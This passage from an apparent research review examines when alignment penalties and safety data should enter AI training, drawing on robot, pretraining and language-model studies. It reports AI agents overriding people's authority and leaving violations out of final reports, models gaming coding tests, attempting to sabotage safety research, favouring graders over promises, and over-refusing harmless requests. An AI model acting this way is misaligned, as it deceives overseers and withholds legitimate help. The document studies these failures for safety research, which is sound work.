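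Some evidence of the same conflict also comes from more realistic tasks. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested agents on office tasks that they could finish only by overriding someone else's authority, such as a manager's right to approve or a customer's right to consent. Telling the agents to persist until the task was complete, and prompting them again whenever they stopped, increased violations. Most of the agents whose runs the researchers judged had written down the rule before breaking it, and their final reports often did not disclose the violation. The study tested finished models, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the behaviour.

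The models trained in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. Shen expects stronger models may start out safer and follow simple rules more reliably, but suspects they could also learn subtler violations in complicated work. Testing this would require training models of several sizes on the same tasks and comparing each one's behavior before and after training.

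## Timing: when the alignment term enters training

In Shen's experiments, a penalty for breaking rules worked far better when it was applied from the start of training than when it was added after the agent had made a habit of breaking them. Timing can matter because training rarely reaches the best policy, and what a model tries next depends on what it has already learned. If training always reached the best policy, timing would not matter, because two runs that end with the same task reward and the same penalty have the same best policy.

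### The case for an early or a late start

A developer can apply the alignment term from the first update, raise its weight gradually, add it once the model can do the task, or teach the behaviour in an earlier training stage. The earliest stage is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text.

Introducing the alignment term early affects exploration. If opening the payroll folder loses reward from the start of training, the office agent gets most of its practice with the finance folder. If the penalty starts after the agent has settled on the payroll folder, the agent may rarely try anything else, which leaves GRPO few compliant attempts to reinforce.

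A late start can also require a larger penalty. Suppose that the agent breaks a rule in 27% of runs, that breaking it earns an extra 0.3 in reward, and that the KL coefficient is 0.1. By the formula for the optimal policy under KL regularization, penalizing each violation by 0.66 from the start brings violations down to 1%. If the developer trains on the task reward alone first, violations rise to 88%. If the second stage keeps the task reward but uses this new model as its reference, it needs a penalty of 0.96 to reach 1%. The penalty is 0.3 larger because it must also undo the first stage's increase in violations. Keeping the original model as the reference would avoid this.

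The argument for adding the penalty later is that an untrained model may learn only to avoid it, like Ma and colleagues' racing car, which stopped skidding but never learned to race. Raising the penalty's weight gradually might avoid the problems of adding it early and of adding it late, but the developer has to choose a schedule. If the model is taught the behaviour in an earlier stage, some of its attempts during reinforcement learning will already comply and can be reinforced, though later training may undo what it learned.

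### Moving the term within one run

Very few experiments change only when an alignment term enters a reinforcement learning run, and the clearest ones use simulated robots. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024), a robot trains on a simpler reward until an automatic rule switches it to the full reward, which includes constraints. A comparison robot trains on the full reward throughout. Both finish training on the same objective, so the design isolates timing well.

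The two-stage method helped more as the weight on the constraints rose. When the constraints interfered with the task, the comparison robot could get stuck satisfying only the constraints, while the two-stage robot learned to do both. Resetting parts of the system at the switch between stages showed that the network's parameters mattered more than the stored experience, so the benefit came mainly from the robot already knowing how to do the task.

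*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) reports the same pattern on a range of tasks, including robot manipulation. Its method records two rewards for every experience, so the second stage can reuse data from the first. It worked best when the robot could learn the task but the added terms discouraged the exploration needed to learn it. These terms cover behaviour in general, not only safety.

The robots did better when the alignment term entered training late, while Shen's agents did better when it entered early. The two results are compatible because Shen's model, unlike an untrained robot, could already do the task before reinforcement learning began.

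An early penalty can still destabilise a language model's training. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains therapy chatbots with GRPO, tested four penalties for safety violations. Penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often made the total reward negative early in training and destabilised the updates. A penalty of 0.1 worked, and with no penalty the violation rate rose from 0.13 to 0.43. The larger penalties probably caused instability by outweighing differences in therapeutic skill between answers. The negative total itself should not matter, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. Each penalty stayed constant for the whole run, so the test doesn't show whether 0.2 would have worked if training had started with a smaller penalty.

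Developers can also phase in a constraint by tightening its limit. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) starts with no limit on violations, bases the next limit on how well the agents kept to the constraints in the first stage, and reduces it to zero over the later stages. Zhang and colleagues' ADRC method similarly uses a moving cost target.

Two recent methods for language models change the strength of a penalty during training, in opposite directions. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about an image by first listing the relevant facts. A penalty on the length of the list rises from zero to full strength over the first 30% of training, so that the model can learn to write a valid list before having to shorten it. *Self-Credit* (2026) penalises repeated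 failed searches heavily at first and more lightly later, to allow more exploration. Neither penalty is an alignment term. Chen and colleagues did not compare a constant penalty with their schedule, which also shifts weight between two sets of rewards at the same time.

There is better evidence on the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of loosening it over several rounds of training. One keeps the original reference model and divides the coefficient by 2 in the second round, by 3 in the third and so on. The other keeps the coefficient fixed but replaces the reference with the latest model after each round. Both have the same optimal policy in every round, provided the earlier rounds reached theirs. In practice, lowering the coefficient worked better than keeping both the coefficient and the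 reference fixed, and replacing the reference worked better still. The paper attributes this to a recent reference keeping the model close to answers that the reward model scores accurately.

### Changing a robot's safeguards as it learns

A developer can change the safeguards around the learner instead of changing the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) introduces an automatic teacher that chooses a safeguard for each stage of a student's training. When the student gets into danger, the safeguard moves it to a safe state. The student must eventually manage without the safeguards, so a Lagrange multiplier penalises it for needing too many rescues.

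One experiment used a grid world with dangerous squares. A strict safeguard sent the student back to the start after each mistake, and students trained only under it did not explore enough to reach the goal. A lenient safeguard moved the student back only one step. Students trained only under it reached the goal but stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes in a way the real task did not allow. The best curriculum started with the lenient safeguard and then switched to the strict one.

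In the second test, a spacecraft had to land on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground. The narrow safeguard kept it close to a safe approach, so it learned quickly but saw little of the environment. The wide safeguard gave it more freedom but slowed learning. The teacher's curriculum used the narrow safeguard first. The table shows averages over ten students.

| Safeguard during training | Final return | Successful landings | Failures during training |
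|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, then wide | 233.8 | 88.4% | 1.6 |
| Narrow only | 183.0 | 72.4% | 1.0 |
| Wide only | 210.6 | 81.4% | 3.4 |
| None | 236.3 | 90.1% | 1,228.8 |

The curriculum nearly matched the performance of unprotected training with a tiny fraction of the failures, and it also worked for students with noisy sensors or a smaller network. Switching safeguards during training was clearly better than keeping either one throughout. The comparison did not include the reverse order, so it is weaker evidence about which safeguard should come first. The teacher also has to train many students to find a good curriculum (30 in the grid world).

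In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) asked whether a robot that will have a safeguard after training should also have it during training. Their safety filter predicts where a simulated drone is heading and makes the smallest correction that keeps it within its limits. One group of drones trained with the filter, a penalty for needing corrections, and starting positions that the filter could keep safe. Another group had the filter only in the final test. With the best penalty, the first group violated the limits in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% for drones trained with neither the filter nor any penalty. In the final test, the first group's average return was 214, compared with 200 for drones trained with neither and 210 for the best version trained with a penalty for violations but no filter.

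Early protection also helped the drones learn in fewer steps. Drones trained with the filter and safe starting positions passed a return of 200 in 40% as many steps as those with standard training, although each step took about five times as long to compute. Some of this improvement came from the safe starting positions, which helped even without the filter.

The drones could also become dependent on the filter. When the researchers removed it, the return of the drones that had scored 214 fell to 31. When the penalty on corrections was ten times as large, the average return was 211 with or without the filter, though the drones still broke some limits without it.

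### Hard and smooth interventions

A safeguard that takes over abruptly can disrupt learning. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, studied this on a cart that balances a pole. Their hard safeguard replaces the learner's action with a safe controller's whenever the system gets too close to its safety boundary. Many unsafe actions then have the same result, so the learner cannot tell which was better.

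Their smooth alternative, AutoSafe, executes a blend of the two actions:

$$a_{\text{executed}}=(1-m)\,a_{\text{learner}}+m\,a_{\text{safe}},\qquad m=\frac{e^{p(1-\Delta)}-1}{e^{p}-1}$$

Here Δ is the safety margin, which falls from 1 in clearly safe states to 0 at the boundary, and p is a setting the agent learns. When half the margin remains, the safe controller has 38% of the control if p is 1, but only 0.7% if p is 10. It has full control at the boundary whatever the value of p.

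Cao and colleagues varied the conflict between the task and safety by giving the learner target positions of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 metres, while the safe controller always steered towards 0. With hard switching and a target of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, interventions became less frequent at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps. The error in the learner's value estimates rose sharply at the same point, and performance suffered. With smooth blending, the safe controller's share of control kept falling for all three targets.

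In the main cart-pole test, the hard safeguard gave an average return of 384.5 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 127.9. AutoSafe averaged 477.7 with a standard deviation of 2.5, almost the same as the 478.6 of an agent with no safeguard. The two protected agents committed no violations, while the unprotected one averaged 74. On other tasks, AutoSafe did far better than the hard safeguard with a simulated drone (740.8 against 17.5) but slightly worse at controlling blood sugar. It was not clearly better with a four-legged robot, where its lead was smaller than the spread between seeds.

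Both safeguards operate from the start of training, so this experiment compares kinds of intervention more than starting times. The smooth version still creates a schedule, because the safe controller's share of control shrinks as the learner improves. It also intervenes earlier than the other safeguard, well before the boundary, which may partly explain its success.

Hard intervention hurt learning in Cao and colleagues' cart, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drones learned well with a similarly firm filter. One likely reason is that the drones' filter changes the proposed action as little as possible, while the cart's safeguard discards it. The drones also received a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, which reflected how far their proposed action was from a safe one.

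### When staging changes the task

Two-stage training can be mistaken for evidence about when to introduce safety if what changes between the stages is the task. In *Navigating Potholes*, Wang, Piersall and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to choose its speed and lane position as it approached a pothole. For the first 300 episodes, the car mostly met large potholes that were hard to steer around, so that it could learn how braking reduces the impact. After that, 30% of the potholes were large and unavoidable, 40% lay in the path of the wheels, and 30% appeared at random positions.

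Over five seeds, the staged version's return rose faster, varied less and ended higher than the same algorithm's did without stages. The stages differed only in their mix of potholes, and the reward weights stayed the same throughout: 20 for avoiding wheel damage, 10 each for avoiding rear-end collisions and for comfort, and 1 for travel time. The result supports teaching a basic safety skill before more complicated manoeuvres, but it does not show when a safety penalty should begin.

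The learning curves are also harder to compare than they look, because the two versions faced different potholes for the first 300 episodes. The return combines safety with comfort and speed, so a higher return does not necessarily mean a safer car.

### Safety data in pretraining

Developers can start training a language model for alignment long before reinforcement learning. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. The interventions rewrote harmful passages to explain their dangers, turned the worst ones into requests followed by refusals, and, in some versions, inserted a marker into unsafe text. They began after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, and until then the models trained only on safe text. A fourth model never received the interventions.

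The best starting point depended on the method used to generate text. With ordinary sampling, which picks each token at random from the ten most probable, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models straight after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. SafeBeam instead develops ten candidate answers at once and drops those that seem most likely to lead to the marker for unsafe text. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant.

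The pattern was similar after further training on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken safeguards. Starting at about 20% gave the safest model with ordinary sampling, and starting at 0% was still best with SafeBeam. But against attacks that search for a string that breaks the model's safeguards, SafeBeam worked better with a start at 20% or 60%, and timing made no noticeable difference with ordinary sampling.

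Starting the interventions early did not reduce ability. Average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2% when interventions started at 0% of training, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% with no interventions. Most of the gap between the 0% and 60% starts came from TriviaQA, where scores were 12.7% and 5.8%. Early starts slightly reduced over-refusal with ordinary sampling but slightly increased it with SafeBeam.

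Models that start safety training earlier also see more safety data, so these models differ in the amount of data as well as its timing. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter too, because more data did not consistently make the models safer. But the same result could occur if timing had no effect and safety peaked at an intermediate amount of data. A cleaner test would give every model the same amount of safety data and vary only when it appears in training.

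In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The added documents cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On topics the documents had not specifically covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

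The effect survived later training. Both models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which included safety examples. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had seen the extra documents then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The early effect of extra documents about misbehaving AI did not last. A model that had seen them was more misaligned than the ordinary model after pretraining (51% against 45%), but less misaligned after the later stages.

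The documents worked almost as well when they were introduced late. Models that saw them throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time after the later stages, compared with 15.2% for models that saw them only in the final 1% of base-model training, with about a tenth as many documents. Having less data should have put the late start at a disadvantage, so this is fairly good evidence that starting early added little. The late start also preserved slightly more ability, with an average benchmark score of 47%, compared with 45% for documents throughout and 49% for the ordinary model. Each figure comes from a single pretraining run, so the gap between 47% and 45% could be chance.

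Both studies bear only indirectly on reinforcement learning. A model in pretraining imitates text rather than trying out actions and earning rewards, so early safety training cannot block its exploration the way an early penalty can. Neither study included a reinforcement learning stage to test whether the effects of this training would last under a task reward that favours violations.

### Early lessons under a later task reward

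A supervised warm-up just before reinforcement learning is a closer test. *SAVeR²* compares training with and without a warm-up that teaches a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about safety. The warmed-up model earned higher training rewards at all three checkpoints. This suggests that it learned faster, but it had also received extra training, and a higher training reward does not guarantee safer behaviour on new requests.

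In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), reinforcement learning weakened a safety procedure that an agent had learned in supervised training. The procedure was for handling medication refill requests and included gathering information before deciding. After supervised training, the agent asked an average of 2.8 questions per case. After reinforcement learning with ordinary GRPO, it asked 1.3, and its score on high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032. With a version that assigned credit more precisely, it asked 1.6 questions and scored 0.043. Total reward still rose, because asking fewer questions was the easiest way to raise it.

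One of the two versions did better for a while, but both eventually gathered too little information. Another measure of performance on high-risk cases stayed at its maximum of 1.00 throughout training, so a developer who looked only at that measure and the total reward would have missed the change.

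## Developers' reports: alignment training in large models

Most of the language models in the experiments so far had at most 8 billion parameters. Developers have also published results from much larger models, or from training close to what they use for their products. In a few cases they trained two models that differed in only one way, so any difference in the results has a clear cause. More often they describe a single run in which many things changed at once.

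### A 5% share of trait data

OpenAI published one of the best controlled comparisons in June 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) had a language model write difficult conversations that test 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations cover 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. In one, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, which would mean updating the robots' software while most of them are working. The scoring criteria favour the least risky workaround over a fleet-wide update.

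The team then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. The baseline trained only on a standard mixture of reinforcement learning data, while the other model trained on that mixture with 5% replaced by trait conversations. On new trait conversations, the baseline scored 0.406 and the trait-trained model scored 0.607.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other people had built for other purposes, covering deception, reward hacking, safety and health advice. Its average lead across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. On the 16 evaluations that used data from real use of OpenAI's products, the average lead was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37.

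Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that the gains depended on the reward, not just on exposure to difficult conversations. They trained another model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. That model was not significantly better than the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait reward produced significant gains on seven.

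In another version, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On a test of reward hacking in impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400, compared with the baseline's 0.136. That is a large improvement for training that involved no code, although a model that scores 0.400 still cheats often.

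### What the trait data cost

The trait-trained model did not lose task performance on the tests that OpenAI ran:

| Test | Baseline | With 5% trait data | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
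| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

Taken at face value, this result is a negative alignment tax. The comparison is much cleaner than the early ones between chat assistants and raw models because both models had the same amount of reinforcement learning. It is still odd that conversations about honesty and risk would raise a software engineering score by seven points. The baseline may have learned more shortcuts during its coding practice and so learned less about solving the problems. The difference could also be luck, since two training runs with the same data can end up at different scores. Repeating both runs with several seeds would help to separate these explanations.

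Instead, the drawback was more frequent refusals. On the alignment evaluations, the refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. Some of that increase is desirable, since many of the prompts ask for something unsafe. In everyday conversations, the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, an increase that none of the tests in the table would detect.

Refusals do not account for most of the alignment gains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the prompts that both models answered, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11 points.

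The experiment tested only one share of trait data, 5%. It shows that training with this share can cause little loss of task performance, but it did not measure the gains or losses at other shares such as 1% or 20%, so it does not trace a Pareto frontier.

### How well the behaviour lasted

The trait-trained model was also harder to push into bad behaviour. When a prompt told the models to give misleading medical guidance, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful medical guidance helped both models about equally, so the trait training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

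The evidence on later training is weaker. OpenAI fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how far the damage spread. On three evaluations of general alignment, the trait-trained model's scores fell by an average of 0.10, and the comparison model's by 0.36. But the comparison model had not yet gone through any reinforcement learning, unlike the baseline used in the rest of the study. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might also make behaviour harder to change. On the health evaluations, which tested the behaviour the fine-tuning taught, the trait-trained model's scores fell nearly as much as the comparison model's (0.26 against 0.33).

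Samyani and Jozdien (2026), two independent researchers, repeated the main experiment in December 2026 with open models and their own data, since OpenAI had not published its training environments. For *Beneficial Trait RL*, they trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps of GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step. They reproduced the core results, with the model improving on traits in domains outside its training, on general alignment benchmarks, and in its resistance to harmful prompts.

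The effects were much weaker in two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that newer models have less room to improve, and that the synthetic data may not have been good enough to teach these models anything new. If they are right, a developer can't assume that a small share of trait data will work on a model that already behaves fairly well. The replication also used LoRA, so it was a much lighter intervention than a full production run.

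### Beam: separate teachers and a fixed safety share

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a different way to balance the two objectives. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection first trained two teacher models from the same checkpoint. It trained the agentic teacher on coding, mathematics and search, and the alignment teacher on safety, factual accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness.

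A third model, the student, then learned from both teachers by training on its own answers (on-policy), as in Fu and colleagues' method. Coding and mathematics prompts always went to the agentic teacher, safety prompts to the alignment teacher, and instruction-following prompts to each teacher half the time. Reflection therefore set the balance through the choice of teacher for each prompt and the share of each kind of prompt, so it never had to combine coding and safety rewards in one formula.

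| Test | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| DeepSWE (software) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90.2 | – | 90.0 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowing when not to answer) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

Across ten tests of coding, mathematics and science, the student beat the agentic teacher on six and fell below it on four, by at most 3.2 points. Learning from both the alignment teacher and the agentic teacher seems to have reduced performance very little. But to measure the alignment tax properly, Reflection would have needed a second student that learned only from the agentic teacher, because the extra stage of training may have raised the coding scores by itself.

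Safety tasks made up a fixed 5% of the mixture in the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning. OpenAI's share was also 5%, but the two are hardly comparable, because OpenAI's trait conversations rewarded situated judgement in many domains, while Beam's safety tasks tested whether the model answered harmless requests and declined harmful ones.

Reflection saw the same pattern across its training iterations. Reinforcement learning made the model better at declining harmful requests and worse at answering harmless ones, and learning from the two teachers then partly reversed both changes. In the released version, reinforcement learning raised the score for declining harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered the score for answering harmless ones by 10.5%, in relative terms. Learning from the teachers then lowered the first score by 4.4% and raised the second by 9.9%. If these changes compound,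 the net effect was about 3.5% more correct refusals and 1.6% fewer harmless requests answered.

The mixture of safety tasks may explain the first half of this pattern. It contained five harmful requests for every harmless one, and the judge passed a response if it declined a harmful request or answered a harmless one. A model that declined everything would therefore have passed 83% of the tasks, and one that answered everything would have passed 17%. Until the model could tell the two kinds of request apart, it would have passed far more tasks by declining than by answering. Reflection did not report a run with a different ratio, so this explanation remains a guess.

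### Model size and over-refusal

Reflection also reported a rare comparison across model sizes. In an early iteration, it trained alignment teachers with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters on the same data with the same recipe. The larger model's over-refusal rate was 48.7% lower in relative terms, but its pass rate on harmful requests was 3.1% lower, meaning it complied with more of them.

The second change is much smaller than the first, but the two figures describe different things. If, for example, the smaller model declined 90% of harmful requests and the 3.1% is also a relative change, the larger model would decline about 87%. Harmful compliance would then rise from 10% to almost 13%, an increase of more than a quarter.

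Even so, the larger model probably had a better frontier rather than just a different position on the old one. In this example, it would lose 3 points on harmful requests but halve over-refusal, which could easily be worth 10 points or more. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' result for larger reward models. However, the evidence is a single comparison on a preliminary version of Reflection's own test, and the conflict remained. The final version of Beam declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

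### Side effects that Reflection had to correct

Some of the trade-offs in Beam's training were between one desirable behaviour and another. Reflection wanted the model to say when it did not know something, so it gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore had a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right was above 50%. Questions scored this way made up about 3% of the training mixture. Before this training, when the model reasoned at length, it gave wrong answers to 41% of the questions it declined to answer when it reasoned briefly. Afterwards the figure was 12%, and accuracy on questions the model knew stayed roughly the same.

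The original model almost never declined to answer, so GRPO had almost no examples of declining to reinforce. Reflection therefore first taught the model to decline through supervised fine-tuning. An earlier five-level reward, which distinguished confident answers from hedged ones, had failed because the judge inferred confidence from wording and the model learned to exploit this.

Training a behaviour for one task also changed how the model behaved in others. Some tool-use exercises required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information, and after training on them it began to ask needless questions in ordinary conversation. Reflection added two penalties to the helpfulness reward, one for padding such as needless questions and one for holding back an answer by asking for clarification or refusing without good reason. It multiplied the helpfulness reward by these penalty factors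 instead of subtracting a weighted amount, and needless questions became less common. Multiplication prevents a high score elsewhere from offsetting a penalty, much as the conditional rewards in the mathematics experiments stopped a model from earning credit for short wrong answers.

*Beam Model Technical Report* gives another reason to be wary of fixed weights. Every two weeks, Reflection asked people to rate the latest model's responses on nine qualities, such as coverage, focus and tone. Early on, coverage most influenced which response people preferred. As the model improved, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. A reward model calibrated at the start would have kept rewarding longer, more complete answers after people had stopped wanting them.

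### Reward hacking in production coding environments

OpenAI and Reflection added alignment data to training in the hope that its effects would spread, whereas Anthropic studied how bad behaviour spreads from flawed task rewards. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) first taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, mainly through synthetic documents. They then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used in production training, where it could pass the tests by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it also began to misbehave in ways that had not been rewarded, including attempts to sabotage safety research.

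Shen's small agents also carried rule-breaking over to new tasks, but those tasks resembled their training tasks. Rule-breaking spread much more widely in Anthropic's model. One explanation is that cheating changes the model's concept of what kind of assistant it is, and an assistant that cheats on tests is also more likely to lie or cause damage. OpenAI's trait study relies on the same idea in the opposite direction.

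Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. Anthropic could prevent cheating with a reward from a preference model, which scores how helpful, honest and harmless a response is, or with a penalty for cheats that a classifier detected. Like the office agent's payroll penalty, either one has to be strong enough to stop the model from learning to cheat routinely.

Safety training based on chat prompts worked less well. The model behaved well in tests that looked like chat but went on misbehaving in agent tasks. The training prompts never put the model in charge of tools or a codebase, so it could earn full reward by behaving well in conversation. When the researchers made the safety prompts more varied, the training worked in agent tasks too.

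This seems to contradict OpenAI's result, in which health conversations alone reduced cheating in code. But OpenAI mixed its trait data into ordinary training from the beginning, while Anthropic was trying to repair a model that had already learned to cheat. Shen found a similar difference between an early penalty and a late one. OpenAI's conversations were also built around pressure and conflicting interests, so they may have resembled agent work more than ordinary chat prompts do. No experiment has yet varied the timing and the content separately in models of this kind.

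Another of Anthropic's remedies is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to cheat, but it no longer learns that it is the kind of assistant that breaks rules, and the misbehaviour mostly does not spread beyond the original cheating. Developers do not have to set a weight on an alignment term, but the resulting model has practised cheating. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite later work in which inoculation still led to some undesirable generalisation.

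In 2026, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's finding with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS, trained on programming-contest problems. The models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs. This suggests that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour but doesn't always. The institute's training problems, models and documents all differed from Anthropic's, so the results don't show which of these makes cheating spread to other behaviour. The team also found that a KL penalty, which developers may add to keep behaviour stable, could make a model's written reasoning a less faithful account of its actions.

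Anthropic later studied what its alignment training should contain. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) found that training on documents explaining the reasons for good behaviour in agent tasks improved alignment on new tests more than training on demonstrations of that behaviour alone. Some of the benefit remained after later reinforcement learning. This result is more encouraging than the one for the clinical agent that lost most of its questioning procedure under a task reward, although the two studies differ in almost every other respect.

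### Obeying the rule or the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. For example, one office agent might stay out of the payroll folder because its manager has forbidden it to go in, and a reward-seeking agent might stay out because it expects a checker to penalise it. Training rewards both agents equally, and they behave identically as long as the checker rewards what the manager wants.

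To measure this, they make two copies of a model and fine-tune them on synthetic documents that make opposite claims. In one test, the first copy learns that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then face a coding task that they can complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The second copy should break the promise more often if the model cares about its developer's wishes, and the first copy should do so more often if the model seeks reward.

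The team applied this to checkpoints from a run in which OpenAI trained its o3 model for capabilities, without safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint could keep promises, and usually did when it predicted that doing so would score better. In some cases, its reasoning mentioned the conflict between keeping a promise and satisfying the grader before it chose to satisfy the grader.

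A second set of tests used harmless coding style questions, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers grew during training. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than graders, the model's preferences changed much less. So the model had become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more responsive to whatever it had read.

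The o3 results are observations from one run and can't show which part of the training caused the change. The cause is clearer in a second experiment, where training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 percentage points in the unmodified model to 86.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, but could not reproduce the increase. Reward-seeking may need more reinforcement learning than Olmo received, a more capable model, or environments that are easier to cheat in.

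An alignment term may teach a reward-seeking model something other than what the developer intends. A penalty for opening payroll would teach the office agent that this checker penalises payroll visits. The violation rate would fall in training and in any test that looks like training, but the agent would behave as before where it expects no grader. Højmark and colleagues cite some early evidence for this worry from a study in which alignment training generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

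### Predicting which behaviours will spread

*Beam Model Technical Report* borrows an equation from population genetics to predict, before a long run, which behaviours the run will make more common. In the equation, p is the fraction of attempts that show some behaviour, and g is how much those attempts outscore the others, in standard deviations of the group's rewards.

GRPO's advantages average to zero within a group. Attempts with the behaviour therefore have an average advantage of g(1 − p), and the others have an average of −gp. Each kind of attempt influences the model in proportion to how often it occurs, which gives gp(1 − p) for the behaviour and −gp(1 − p) against the alternatives. The log-odds of the behaviour, L = log(p/(1 − p)), then change at the rate

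$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2k\,g\,p\,(1-p)$$

where k is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Reflection measured p and g from a few dozen groups before training began, and estimated k from one finished run.

The equation implies that a rare behaviour spreads very slowly at first. If g stays constant, growing from 1% to 2% takes nearly half the time needed to grow from 1% to 50%, so a developer who checks the model halfway through might see nothing wrong. A behaviour that has become almost universal also declines very slowly at first, because p(1 − p) is small at both ends. Shen's agent broke the rules in 27.1% of API runs before training and in 91.7% after it was trained on the task reward and then trained further on the same reward. If g were equal in both cases, a penalty would reduce the log-odds of rule-breaking 2.6 times as fast at 27.1% as at 91.7%.

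Reflection used a related equation to predict how much each component of the reward would rise, and tested it on 318 training runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based only on the best score the model could reach in several attempts before training. The behaviour equation also correctly predicted whether certain mild bad habits, such as relying on templates and adding unnecessary formatting, would grow or shrink under different rewards, and Reflection used it to choose changes that removed them. The method has not been tested on a harder case like deception, which is much rarer at the start of training and harder to detect.

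It is also doubtful that g is constant for the conflicts that matter most, because the payroll shortcut's advantage shrinks as the office agent gets better at honest search. A measurement before training would then overestimate how far the violation will spread. If the agent instead gets better at using the shortcut, the measurement would underestimate the spread.

A behaviour can also become more common during training without increasing reward itself, if it tends to occur together with something that does. An agent that looks through more folders may write better reports and also open the payroll folder by accident more often. Opening that folder would then have a positive g even if the payroll data never helped. A penalty for opening it and a clearer list of permitted folders would both reduce the violations, but only the clearer list would address their cause.

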